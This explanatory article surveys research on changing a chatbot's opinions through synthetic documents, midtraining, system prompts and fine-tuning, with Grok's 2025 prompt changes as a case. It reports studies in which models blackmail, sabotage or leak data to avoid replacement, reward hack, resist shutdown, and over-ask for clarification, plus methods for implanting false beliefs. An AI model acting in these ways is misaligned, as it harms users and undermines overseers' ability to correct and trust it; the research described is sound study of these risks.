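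### Implausible claims and unwanted mentions

The method is weakest when a claim contradicts basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict such failures from the probability the model assigned to the false claim before training, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

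Even when training succeeded, the models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. After training on documents about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention the drug to someone who asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages reduced these mentions, and so did the tag from step 4, probably because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after seeing the tag. Some unwanted mentions remained. Using fewer documents reduced them further but also weakened the belief.

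The car-ban developer should therefore check the model's answers about parking, buses and house prices for unprompted discussion of car bans, which can appear even when an answer is correct.

### Training on many facts at once

Each new claim normally needs its own documents and training run. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to teach a model to accept any claim it is given. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in a marked place in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. They then put a fact the model had never seen in that place and asked questions about it.

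An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without referring to the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

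Increasing the variety of the training data again helped more than increasing its volume. In a small experiment with 40 training facts, belief in new facts was 0.21 with ten documents per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, so going beyond 100 documents per fact added little. Belief in new facts kept rising as more training facts were added.

The beliefs were shallower than those from separate training runs, and the model gave way more often when the user pushed back. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, which suggests that it was mostly following an instruction. Newer and larger models may be harder to convince in this way, although Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary document training worked at least as well in larger models.

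Training on documents alone also made Qwen3-8B assert the false facts when the prompt didn't mention them. Sutradhar and Roger dealt with this by adding ordinary requests and the original model's answers to the training data. Like Gangadhar and Stratos's unrelated facts, these examples taught the model which prompts the change should not affect.

Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for research, not for models that the public uses, and they tested it only on facts. A developer would gain little from using it to change one opinion, but the results raise the possibility that training on hundreds of opinions together would make each one generalise better than training on it alone.

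### From facts to opinions

It is much less certain that any of this works for opinions. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and list value-laden beliefs as an open question. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares the two kinds of training more directly. Besides the experiment with liberal and conservative conversations, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of medical conditions.

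| Training data | Directly related questions | More distant questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that state political views | Shifted | Shifted less with distance | Changed behaviour on a test of gender bias |
| Documents that present facts | Shifted | No shift | No change |

The documents changed how favourably the models wrote about factory farming when asked about it, but not what they did in tasks. This conflicts with the cake experiment, where a claim about baking affected the code for a smart oven. One explanation is that a smart oven needs a temperature, so the implanted fact determines part of the answer. A fact about factory farming or car bans rarely determines a decision. A model could learn from 10,000 documents that car bans reduce shops' trade by a tenth and still recommend a ban because it gives clean air more weight.

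The comparison doesn't show that conversations are better than documents in general, because the political conversations expressed a broad outlook while the documents covered three particular subjects, and the tasks also differed. Slocum and colleagues got similar results from conversations and documents that taught the same claim, so the content probably matters more than the format. Text that states a preference may be better at changing a model's preferences than text that supplies facts.

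Documents can teach a model a value-laden view if they express it themselves. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. The trained model passed the tests of belief depth. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied the view to related tasks and defended it in debate.

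Jose and Stastny then trained the model to cheat on programming problems. Models that learn to cheat often start to misbehave in other ways, such as fabricating evidence against a colleague. This spread should have been weaker if the model had really come to see cheating as acceptable. In a model not trained on the documents, stating in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable did prevent the spread. The spread was worse in the model trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat with neither the documents nor the statement.

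Documents worked better when they created a new association. A model trained on documents that linked reward hacking to certain ethical stances also adopted those stances when it later learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, documents can add a new association more predictably than they can override an old one. A patch on car bans is an override, because the model already associates the subject with answering yes. Further training might therefore change a patched model in ways that tests of its current answers would not predict. The same concern applies to the projects listed in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) that mix synthetic documents into earlier training to instil values.

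The developer also has to decide what the documents about car bans should assume. "Informed people disagree about car bans" is plausible, so a model would probably learn it from the documents. But thousands of texts about disagreement could also make the model less likely to say that car-free centres have cleaner air, an answer that should stay the same. The documents would have to report the evidence accurately and limit the disagreement to how people weigh it. A council report might give the measured fall in pollution and change in shop takings, then include two members' opposing recommendations.

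## Teaching a principle or giving a standing instruction

A developer can give the model a general principle from which the wanted answers follow, instead of correcting its opinions one at a time. For the car ban, the principle might be to give no verdict on a policy when informed people disagree about how to weigh its effects, and to answer plainly when they broadly agree. A model that applied this principle would set out both sides of the car ban and still say yes to replacing lead pipes, even if its training data contained neither question. The developer can train the principle into the weights or write it into the system prompt.

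### Two explanations for the same cheese preferences

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a description of how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Developers usually teach a model to follow such a document by fine-tuning it on conversations in which the assistant follows it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that these conversations don't make clear why the assistant behaves that way. They add an earlier stage, called midtraining, in which the model trains on documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. Midtraining comes after the model has learned from general text and before it learns to act as an assistant.

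They illustrate the method with a small experiment:

1. Write two specs that explain the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explains them by the value of affordable, accessible things, the other by a liking for things associated with American culture.
2. Generate varied documents that discuss each spec, such as memos, research reports and blog posts.
3. Train one copy of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on each set of documents.
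4. Fine-tune both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant states the cheese preferences.
5. Test both copies on subjects that the conversations did not cover.

The first copy preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The two copies had trained on the same conversations, so the difference must come from the documents.

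Documents praising affordability might have this effect without the conversations about cheese, so Li and colleagues also trained copies on the documents and general conversations that didn't mention cheese. These copies moved less towards the intended value than copies trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The comparison covers four training runs with different random seeds. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to explain the preference as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

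Like the single car-ban example, the cheese conversations fit several rules equally well. The model could learn to prefer what is affordable, what is American, or just these particular cheeses. The documents made it more likely to learn one of these rules. A developer could use the same method to teach a model that it withholds a verdict on car bans because people weigh the effects differently, not because the question is about city policy. But trying to change a single opinion can change others too. In this experiment, a developer who cared only about cheese would also have changed the model's political views.

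### Repeating the experiment on other models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents change what a model learns from the cheese conversations, or simply shift its values on their own. If T is the share of answers that fit the value, the test is whether

T(documents, cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

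In a made-up example, 40% of answers are pro-American with neither kind of training, 45% after the cheese conversations alone, 60% after the documents alone and 75% after both. The sum is 75 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 10 points, which is the difference between the 15 points the cheese conversations add in a model trained on the documents and the 5 points they add in a model that wasn't.

Testing six models on two values gave 12 such sums, which averaged about 6 points. Six were clearly above zero, one was marginal, and the other five could have been zero. For Llama, the model in the original experiment, the sum was 16 points for the American value and −4 for affordability, which is within the margin of error. In three of the six models, the pro-American documents had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct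 some of the data and scoring, so noise may explain some of the inconsistency. Still, the documents often changed a model's values on their own, whatever the fine-tuning was about.

In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues used an invented world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another describes dispatchers who minimise cost. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and cost favour the same crew, and tested them on assignments in which the two conflict. A model with about 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the cost documents.

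These preferences were fragile. When 164 of the 8,192 training assignments (2%) favoured cost over the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Similarly, a model that has learned a principle about disputed policies could explain it well but draft one-sided transport plans if a few hundred of its fine-tuning examples happen to take sides.

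The documents also did little to help with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In one experiment, the training assignments used only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the same model made the right choice 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. A model with 27 billion weights made the right choice 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them.

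### Teaching reasons for good behaviour

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a safety problem. A model working as a company's email agent receives information that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. In the 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, midtraining followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%, respectively. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

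They then compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for each, and the third divided each rule into many detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour, but reasons did more than subrules to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rules forbid. Qwen2.5 misused rules in this way in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. A bare rule against taking sides on car bans could lead to a milder version of this problem if a model cited it to avoid saying that car-free centres have cleaner air.

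In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's own models. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and used test scenarios to measure how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Added training conversations | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
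| The assistant resists temptation in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of such scenarios and answers | 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the right action in thousands of near-copies of the test made only a modest difference until the reasons were added, which made a large one. However, training on these test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. The model trained on advice conversations had the best overall score on that audit, even though those conversations look quite unlike the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the assistant takes no action. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov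 and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

For the car ban, an equivalent set might be conversations where a teacher or journalist asks how to present a disputed policy fairly. None would need to mention cars.

Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. However, the model still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The car-ban developer should try both forms, because a model may learn a principle as a fact about a named assistant without applying it consistently to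 its own answers.

### Weaker results at OpenAI and mixed ones at Google

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well when tempted to misbehave. They trained a second copy on similar documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, mostly on mathematics and code, with no safety training.

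On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order, with the copy trained on good behaviour scoring highest. The gaps were smaller on textbook questions, which were a little less like the documents. In chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored similarly on all but two measures, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on one of those two. Both matched or beat the copy that had seen no such documents. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make misbehaviour more prominent to the model.

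In June 2026 a team at Google DeepMind adapted the methods of Li, Kutasov and their colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits, then generated documents about a Gemini with those traits and conversations in which the assistant displays them while giving difficult advice. The tests were deliberately unlike those conversations. In one, a simulated patient tried to get the model to confirm delusions, and in another an auditor spent five turns trying to provoke a violation. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on every safety test, though sometimes only mildly. Midtraining on the documents improved results on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from the conversations.

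The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks on midtraining without a positive result, and its models often became much less capable. Some early models could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team recommends starting from a model that has not yet learned to chat, so that the documents can't erase that skill, and mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning.

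A model could also overgeneralize from the conversations. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did, each reasonable by itself. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" If the data contain too many cases of "in situation X, do Y", a model can reduce its loss by learning "always do Y". Similarly, if every conversation about policy ends without a verdict, the model could learn never to give one, which is another reason to include questions like the one about lead pipes.

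### Why the findings differ

One likely reason is the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues next used conversations that demonstrated the behaviour the documents explained, and Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's later training was on mathematics and code, so it didn't reward the model for acting on what it had learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) saw a similar loss in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 documents to teach it compassion towards animals, and it scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. But the advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so the initial comparison doesn't show that the format caused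 the higher score.

The type of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous tasks, using a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first. The charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points over a control after fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning.

Later training can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues also reduced blackmail by training on documents and then only on a general set of conversations. The content of the documents probably matters too. OpenAI used stories and articles about fictional AIs in particular situations, while many of the Anthropic documents describe Claude's own character and the principles behind it.

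The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' safety results, and much of the evidence from Kutasov and colleagues, come from blackmail and similar scenarios. In OpenAI's experiments, blackmail was also the only chat test on which documents about good behaviour clearly beat those about bad behaviour. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the companies' models, so their relative importance is unknown.

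For the car ban, these experiments suggest that documents explaining a principle work best when combined with conversations that apply it, including some about car bans. They don't support relying on the documents alone to determine how the model answers a question the fine-tuning never covers.

### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt changes the text the model responds to and leaves the weights unchanged. It takes effect in the next conversation, and deleting it restores the old behaviour. A developer could therefore write "Give no verdict on whether cities should ban private cars" and test the result within minutes.

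Even an instruction about one belief can alter answers on other subjects. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, gave three models system prompts that cast them as believers in a particular conspiracy theory and told them not to mention it. They asked the models general political questions that did not refer to the theory. They converted the answers to vectors, averaged them separately for the original and altered prompts, and measured how similar the two averages were. They shuffled the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produced a similarity that low. The test flagged 185 of 186 altered prompts and gave two false alarms in 114 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. The test detects a difference but does not show its direction or size, so some of the shifts may be small.

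A model can show such shifts without firmly adopting a view. Slocum and colleagues found that a model given a claim through its system prompt often abandoned the claim when challenged.

### Grok's changing instructions

The best-known public case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk complained publicly about particular answers, and xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025. TechCentral reported that xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. xAI has a public collection of them there. The table combines reports from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, PolitiFact and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

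| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Do not name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation | Users discovered the block, which was brief; xAI blamed an employee |
| May | A warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, added by an employee acting alone | Grok brought up the subject unprompted until xAI disabled the change |
| Early July | Assume that media viewpoints are biased, and do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks; xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt |
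| 11 July | Act more independently and do not blindly trust mainstream media | Many answers moved to the right |

Some changes to Grok's instructions followed complaints about a specific answer. One such answer was about whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under its 16 May instructions, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Under the 6 July instructions, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

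Musk also objected when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and he promised to fix this by the next morning. Grok then named low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that, after the early July change, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

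The instructions about tone and trust in the media also moved Grok's answers on subjects they did not mention, and not all in the direction Musk wanted. The New York Times put 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok under its successive system prompts. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper. Fewer than about one in six answers can have stayed where they were.

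Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced a statement from Grok's account that attributed its antisemitic posts of 8 July to three lines in its instructions. One was that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two, which look harmless, were to match the tone and context of the post and to reply like a human in an engaging way. According to the statement, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Testing each instruction with polite, neutral questions would probably have missed this, because the harm depended on what users wrote.

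Another problem was that Grok 4, which xAI introduced that month, looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions (Techdirt, *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform*, 2025). According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line telling Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

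### Prompt changes and retraining in the Grok record

The New York Times test is the best evidence that the prompts themselves changed Grok's answers. The reporters ran Grok with its past prompts through xAI's developer interface, instead of comparing posts that Grok had written months apart. They also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

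But such a test can only replay prompts that outsiders know about, and the published record is incomplete. Willison could not find the line about offending politically correct people in xAI's published prompt history, which the company updated by hand.

The cause is even less clear for a change in Grok's climate answers that came with a new model. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the third generation of Grok promoted fringe views on climate that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok attributed it to steps xAI had taken to make it politically neutral. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, and the change could have come from new weights, new instructions or both.

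In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3, using simulated users who revealed their politics in small talk. On abortion, Grok 4.3 stopped adapting its position to liberal users but still adapted it to conservative ones. Grok also adapted its answers on gun control, which the user had not yet mentioned. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually can't tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced a given behaviour.

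Web search can also influence a chatbot's answers. In a test of nearly 500 elections, Grok recommended the Republican candidate 92% of the time, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found hidden instructions in some requests. A developer who sees an unwanted opinion in a chatbot with web access should repeat the question with search switched off before changing anything. If the opinion disappears, the sources the chatbot found are a more likely cause than its weights.

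### Choosing a route for one opinion

For a single opinion, a system prompt is the easiest method to try. It needs no training data, can name the subject exactly, and can be withdrawn quickly, as xAI did within days more than once. But an instruction that names one subject can still affect conversations about others. In the May incident, Grok raised South Africa with users who had not asked about it. A longer instruction that also describes when it applies may help, although the Grok reports include no test of this. The instruction also takes up space in every conversation, including unrelated ones, and has no effect where the developer doesn't control the prompt, as with the business version of Grok or a model whose weights anyone can download.

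Teaching a principle by midtraining costs more. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents in one set of experiments, which would cost between about $30 and $165 to generate at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid. Training, better models for rewriting the documents, and repeated tests would add to this, but the weeks of failed attempts at Google DeepMind suggest that staff time would be the largest expense. A developer with a finished chatbot would also be starting midtraining later than usual, but wouldn't necessarily have to go back to an earlier version of the model. In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues say they ran the email-agent experiments on models that had already learned to act as assistants.

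The choice depends mainly on whether the developer has a reason that applies only to car bans. If the reason is that informed people weigh the effects differently, it applies equally to congestion charges, rent control and nuclear power, and a model that learns the principle should stop giving verdicts on those too. A developer who would welcome that should teach the principle, but one who is happy with the model's verdict on congestion charges wants only an exception, and is better off with an instruction or a patch that names car bans.

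The developer can also use an instruction to generate the training data. Kutasov and colleagues put extra instructions in the system prompt when they generated answers, then removed them before fine-tuning, so that the model learned to answer that way without the instructions. The Google DeepMind team did the same with its list of traits. For the car ban, the developer would generate answers to many different questions with the instruction, discard those that still favour one side or withhold an answer about air quality, and train on the rest together with ordinary conversations.

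## Checking for changes in answers that should have stayed the same

Whichever method the developer uses, the patch can unintentionally change other answers. Some of this damage is easy to see. For example, after Cao and colleagues edited one politician's stance in a model, it mostly stopped reporting other politicians' stances correctly. A change of outlook is harder to notice because each new answer can be fluent and reasonable even when the answers as a whole lean in a new direction.

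### How economics answers shifted views on crime and taste

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) measured how a language model's outlook changed after fine-tuning on dry economics answers. They wrote 200 questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and had a Claude model answer each one as a market-oriented economist, as an economist who stresses market failures and inequality, and as a balanced textbook. They told it to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They checked every answer, and all three sets passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

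They call the range of topics on which a model's answers shift the *breadth* of generalisation. To measure it, they asked open questions on subjects outside the training data, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The shift on a prompt p is

Δ(p) = s̄(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄(p, original model)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. A category counts towards breadth if its average shift is significantly different from zero. Negative numbers in the table are shifts to the right.

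| Questions about | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten ideological categories | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

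Both slanted copies shifted in all ten ideological categories, but their answers about hobbies, which served as a control, barely moved. Judges from three other model families gave almost the same pattern of shifts, and so did a test with no judge, in which the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer. The original model chose the left-coded answer 70% of the time, the right-trained copy 42% and the left-trained copy 86%. The copies' accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one point of the original model's.

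Training data for ordinary business purposes had similar effects. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fifty answers written as advice from a human-resources consultant, with a focus on diversity and inclusion, shifted it left about 90% as much as fine-tuning on the left-leaning economics answers did.

Graham and colleagues also used 170 leading prompts, half meant to draw out far-right views and half far-left ones. Some of the trained models' answers endorsed racial pseudoscience or political violence. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, the original model averaged 0.09 on the far-right prompts and 0.11 on the far-left ones. The right-trained copy averaged 0.28 and 0.31, respectively, and the left-trained copy 0.17 and 0.37. Both copies became more extreme in both directions, which an average left–right score would not show.

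### Balanced training has a direction too

The balanced copy is the most relevant to the car-ban patch, which also trains a model to set out both sides. The balanced copy moved to the right in all ten categories, though only by 0.05 on average. GPT-4.1 had started slightly left of the midpoint, at about 0.58, so part of this was movement towards the centre. But that can't fully explain the change, because the balanced copy scored 0.28 for extremity on the far-right prompts, the same as the right-trained copy. Perhaps it had learned to discuss any claim in an even tone, including claims that the original model rejected.

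When Graham and colleagues rewrote the same arguments in the conversational style of a chat assistant, the average shifts shrank to −0.13 for right-leaning training, +0.16 for left-leaning and −0.02 for balanced. This is a reason to write the car-ban answer in the model's usual style, but doing so isn't a complete remedy, since the balanced copy in this style still scored 0.22 on the far-right prompts.

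The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights. Its answers shifted by −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training. Balanced training shifted them by −0.06, which is further to the right than right-leaning training did. When Gemma had to choose between two answers, right-leaning training had the larger effect. It cut the share of left-coded choices from 39% to 21%, while balanced training cut it to 32%. A developer therefore can't assume that balanced data won't change a model's politics.

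Mixing in neutral data weakened both shifts, but unevenly. Graham and colleagues added 200 ordinary requests, about programming and everyday tasks, to each set of 200 slanted examples. The average left shift halved to 0.10 and remained significant in all ten categories, while the right shift fell to 0.02 and remained significant in two. The difference may be because GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so both its original lean and the neutral examples counteracted the right-leaning answers. None of the added data was political, so the experiment doesn't show what effect adding questions like the one about lead pipes would have had.

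### Previewing a side effect in the prompt

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples in a model's prompt and leaving its weights alone. Graham and colleagues used it to find out how much of the shift came from training itself. They put five of the training questions and answers in the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws of examples. *Amplification* is the gap between the two shifts:

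amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

On new economics questions, prompting with the examples produced most of the shift that training on them did. The right-leaning set shifted answers by −0.21 with prompting and −0.26 with training, and the left-leaning set by +0.17 and +0.24. On other topics, prompting with left-leaning examples shifted answers by 0.13 to 0.19, slightly less than training did. Prompting with right-leaning examples hardly shifted answers on most other topics, whereas training on them shifted answers by about 0.2.

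A developer can run this preview in minutes, before paying for any training. If five car-ban answers in the prompt make the model hedge about lead pipes, the patch probably will too. The patch may still cause that hedging even if the answers in the prompt don't.

### A change with no consistent direction

Training can also change a model's political answers without giving them a recognisable slant. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion weights, to name favourite sports teams. One copy learned 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other learned 98 naming teams from coastal states. In every example, the question was "What's your favorite sports team?" and the answer was just a team's name.

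Terry predicted that the southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Each copy then rated its support for things such as gay marriage, immigration and the two main parties from 0 to 9. The original model had put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both copies spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. But the two copies' ratings were similar, and neither copy leaned clearly conservative or liberal. Both became more favourable to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one.

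When asked to explain their most unusual ratings, the copies sometimes defended them and sometimes contradicted them or wrote nonsense. Terry suggests two explanations but tested neither: the copies may have learned to express opinions, which the original usually said it didn't have, or they may have become less coherent.

Training on musical taste gave a model a clear political slant, though musical taste seems as remote from politics as sports loyalties do. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music over pop and hip-hop. On the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, the model moved from the left-libertarian quarter to the right-authoritarian one. The training questions varied, and many answers gave reasons, such as a dislike of "filthy" lyrics. Six other models labelled the answers without knowing the intended side, and when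 they saw a political association, it was mostly the intended one. An answer that only names a sports team gives a model much less information.

### Why reading the training data is not enough

Research on these side effects grew out of work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned well beyond programming. Other researchers produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice and on reward hacking, and some traced it to features inside the model that represent a persona. Betley and colleagues later trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer as if it were the 19th century. Graham and colleagues' work on economics answers extends the idea to training data that contains nothing harmful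 or false.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is hard to spot the danger by reading the examples before training. Its automatic search found 6,575 small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that look ordinary but produce a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. One dataset of everyday questions and answers made the model apologise repeatedly when criticised.

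The search used a model with 1.7 billion weights, but 72% of the datasets also had their effect in all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples and picked a likely side effect from a list of eight. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets had several effects. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", an effect that two thirds of the sampled datasets had.

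These numbers don't measure how often ordinary datasets have side effects, because Ye and colleagues looked for datasets that do. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. A developer who finds no side effect in one training run should therefore repeat the run before relying on the result.

### When a behaviour stays with its prompt

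A trained behaviour can also depend on the system prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a language model's default persona, the one it shows without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. On their account, training in a context close to the default changes this shared persona, so the new behaviour appears in every context, but if the training context calls up a very different character, the behaviour mostly stays in that context.

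They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, under 15 system prompts, one prompt at a time. They taught four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering the user and reward hacking. (The goblins come from an incident at OpenAI, where a fondness for creature metaphors spread from a "nerdy" persona to other conversations.) That made 120 fine-tuned models, each of which they tested under its own training prompt and under others. They define the narrowness of a behaviour as

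narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

To measure how far a prompt was from the default, they ran 10,000 web texts through the untrained model under each prompt and averaged its internal activity at the end of the input. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between that average and the average with no system message. Greater distance correlated with greater narrowness, with an average correlation across the four behaviours of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1.

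A correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variation unexplained, and distance might not be the cause, so Zhao and colleagues changed the distance directly. They first used general web text to train a model to answer the same way under a "playful mentor" prompt as under no prompt. They then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. The extra training may have had other effects, but narrowness fell less when they matched the mentor prompt to other personas instead.

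They also devised a way to confine a behaviour, which they call persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + average over x of KL( f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f(· | default, x) )

Here f₀ is the original model, f is the model in training and x is a user's message. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the term penalises any change in the answers the model gives without a system message. The table shows how often two behaviours appeared after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

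| Model and behaviour | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56% → 61% | 39% → 5% |
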